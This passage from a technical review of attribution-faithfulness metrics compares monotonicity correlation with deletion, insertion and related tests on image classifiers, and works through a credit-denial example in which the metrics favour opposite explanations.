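A method can have a positive monotonicity correlation even if its maps reveal little about why the model chose one class over another. Deconvolution and Guided Backprop produce almost the same map for every class. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, their maps for two different classes average 0.9999 and 0.98, respectively. Deconvolution's monotonicity correlation is still between 0.10 and 0.30. A map that only traces the object would probably score well too, because replacing part of the object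 usually changes the output more than replacing part of the background.

The table shows the monotonicity correlation for five methods on ResNet-50. Guided Grad-CAM combines Guided Backprop with a Grad-CAM heatmap, and its maps for different classes are also very similar, with a similarity of 0.86.

| Method | Flowers | ImageNet | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
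| Gradient times input | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Integrated gradients, 16 noise baselines | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.30 |

Monotonicity correlation and Faithfulness Estimate both rank Guided Backprop above ordinary integrated gradients on the same two of the three datasets. Deletion and faithfulness correlation rank integrated gradients higher on all three.

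The monotonicity correlation also can't distinguish a signed gradient from its absolute value. Both average 0.252 over the six combinations. Faithfulness Estimate, as this study computes it, also gives them equal scores, but their insertion scores differ, at 0.244 and 0.346 respectively.

The ranking of the methods is also unstable. Integrated gradients with a black baseline ranks third on flowers with ResNet-50 but last on ImageNet and pets. Across the six combinations, gradient times input and the 16-baseline method each rank first on monotonicity correlation twice, and Guided Grad-CAM and an adaptive version of integrated gradients once each. By contrast, the 16-baseline method ranks first in all six combinations on deletion and faithfulness correlation, in five on Faithfulness Estimate and in four on insertion.

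Thirteen methods and variants ran on all six combinations, so we can rank them by their average score on each metric and compare the rankings. Among the five faithfulness metrics, the rankings from all but the monotonicity correlation correlate with one another at between 0.58 and 0.93. The monotonicity correlation's ranking correlates at 0.01 with insertion's, 0.08 with deletion's, 0.27 with Faithfulness Estimate's and 0.42 with faithfulness correlation's. With only 13 methods, a value below about 0.56 could easily be chance. The four metrics that agree may share a bias, so their agreement doesn't prove them right, but *DocXEval* also found that the monotonicity correlation was the outlier on a different kind of model.

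Some of the ranking may come from the choice of baseline. The study scales pixel values from −1 to 1, so gradient times input treats 0, a medium grey, as the absent value. The test replaces pixels with ImageNet's mean colour, which is close to that grey. Gradient times input is therefore a rough estimate of the change the test measures, and it has the highest average score of the 13 methods. Integrated gradients with a black baseline has the lowest. Kavak and Wachinger chose the mean colour partly to avoid matching the black baseline. But their own noise baselines are centred on grey, so the choice may favour their method on all the metrics that replace pixels.

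### Why faithfulness metrics disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that we should expect such conflicts. An explanation is faithful if it is accurate about the model, but a list of numbers can be read as a prediction of what happens when each feature changes, a ranking, or a selection of the top few features. Each metric tests one of these readings.

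They break a metric down into the altered inputs it uses, what it records about the model's response to each, and how it combines the records into a score. They rewrite eight existing metrics this way, none of them monotonicity tests. The table breaks down the three tests that add or remove features in the same way, though more loosely, and includes deletion for comparison.

| Metric | Inputs it compares | What it records | How it combines the records |
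|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail | Neighbouring partial inputs, built up from the baseline | Whether the output fell | One fall fails the explanation |
| Growing increments | Three partial inputs in a row | Whether the second change was at least as large | Share of successes |
| Monotonicity correlation | The real input, and the same input with one feature lost | Average loss, paired with the absolute attribution | Rank correlation |
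| Deletion | The real input, and versions without its top-ranked features | How far the output fell | Average |

Shanklin and colleagues define their scheme as comparing the real input with one altered input at a time, so only the monotonicity correlation and deletion fit it. The pass-or-fail and growing-increments tests mostly compare altered inputs with one another. They also depend on the order of the outputs, but a score in the scheme can depend only on which results occur and how often.

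A credit example from their paper shows how two metrics can give their better scores to opposite explanations. US law requires a lender that turns down an applicant to state the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and high utilisation (using most of one's available credit) together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. A record of delinquency adds 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The applicant has all four problems, and the reference applicant has none.

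Baseline Shapley gives 2 each to history and utilisation, 3 to delinquency and 2.5 to inquiries. Feature Ablation gives 4, 4, 3 and 2.5. Scoring both on the log-odds, with the reference applicant as the baseline, gives these results:

| Metric | Baseline Shapley | Feature Ablation | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail | pass | pass | neither |
| Growing increments | 0.67 | 0.67 | neither |
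| Monotonicity correlation | −0.78 | 1 | Feature Ablation |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 4.69 | 3.94 | baseline Shapley |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 3.81 | 4.56 | baseline Shapley |

Neither attribution contains an error. A lender who can name only two reasons would choose delinquency and inquiries using Shapley values, because they have the largest shares of the total. Using Feature Ablation, the lender would choose history and utilisation, because correcting either would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the others. Shanklin and colleagues point out that if the utilisation figure were a mistake, a notice based on Shapley values would give the applicant no reason to check it.

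They argue that the purpose of the notice should determine which method to use, and that someone has to justify that choice. They don't conclude that single replacements are always better, because when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, single replacements give credit to neither.

The purpose of an explanation can also narrow the choice of baseline. The official interpretation of the lending rules gives two example methods for selecting the reasons for a denial, one of which compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Shanklin and colleagues therefore favour a reference applicant who only just qualifies. A monotonicity test of a denial notice should use the same reference applicant, rather than a vector of zeros or an ideal customer.

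Using too few random draws to estimate the monotonicity correlation causes measurement error, which more draws will fix. But replacing the draws with a fixed baseline changes what the correlation measures, so extra computation will not make the two versions agree.

This account fits the conflict over Flow-IG well, where the metrics use different standards for how interacting features should share credit. It is a weaker defence of the pass-or-fail test, because when that test restores every feature in an additive model, it gives no information about rankings, whatever its purpose.

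### Checking the tests themselves

Few studies have checked whether better explanations get better monotonicity scores. Shanklin and colleagues cite several attempts to evaluate faithfulness metrics in general. One compares metrics by how often they rate faithful explanations above random ones, another applies reliability tests from psychometrics, and a third, MetaQuantus, aims to identify reliable metrics. XAI-Bench did score random weights with a monotonicity test, and most methods scored only slightly better.

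We can run the first kind of check by hand on a small model because the correct attribution is known. The table compares the exact Shapley values with all six possible rankings of three inputs for three of the earlier models. Features go from 0 to 1, and the monotonicity correlation resets them to 0.

| Model | Pass-or-fail | Growing increments | Monotonicity correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 + 0.1a + 0.2b + 0.4c | ties with 6 | beats 5, ties with 1 | beats 5, ties with 1 |
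| xy + 0.3z | ties with 6 | ties with 4, loses to 2 | beats 6 |
| max(x, y) + 0.3z | ties with 6 | beats 2, ties with 4 | loses to 6 |

The tie in the first row is with the correct ranking itself, so both graded tests work perfectly on the additive model. Interactions make them fail in different ways. The monotonicity correlation is always right when x and y are both necessary and always wrong when either is enough. The last row is more worrying in practice because images and text often contain several pieces of evidence for the same prediction. The words "coup" and "guinea" may have been an example of this in the news classifier.

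A tester can shuffle each attribution for a trained network and count how often the score drops. The tester doesn't need to know the correct attribution, only to assume that a real one should usually score higher than its shuffled copy. Neither *DocXEval* nor Kavak and Wachinger report this comparison for their monotonicity scores.
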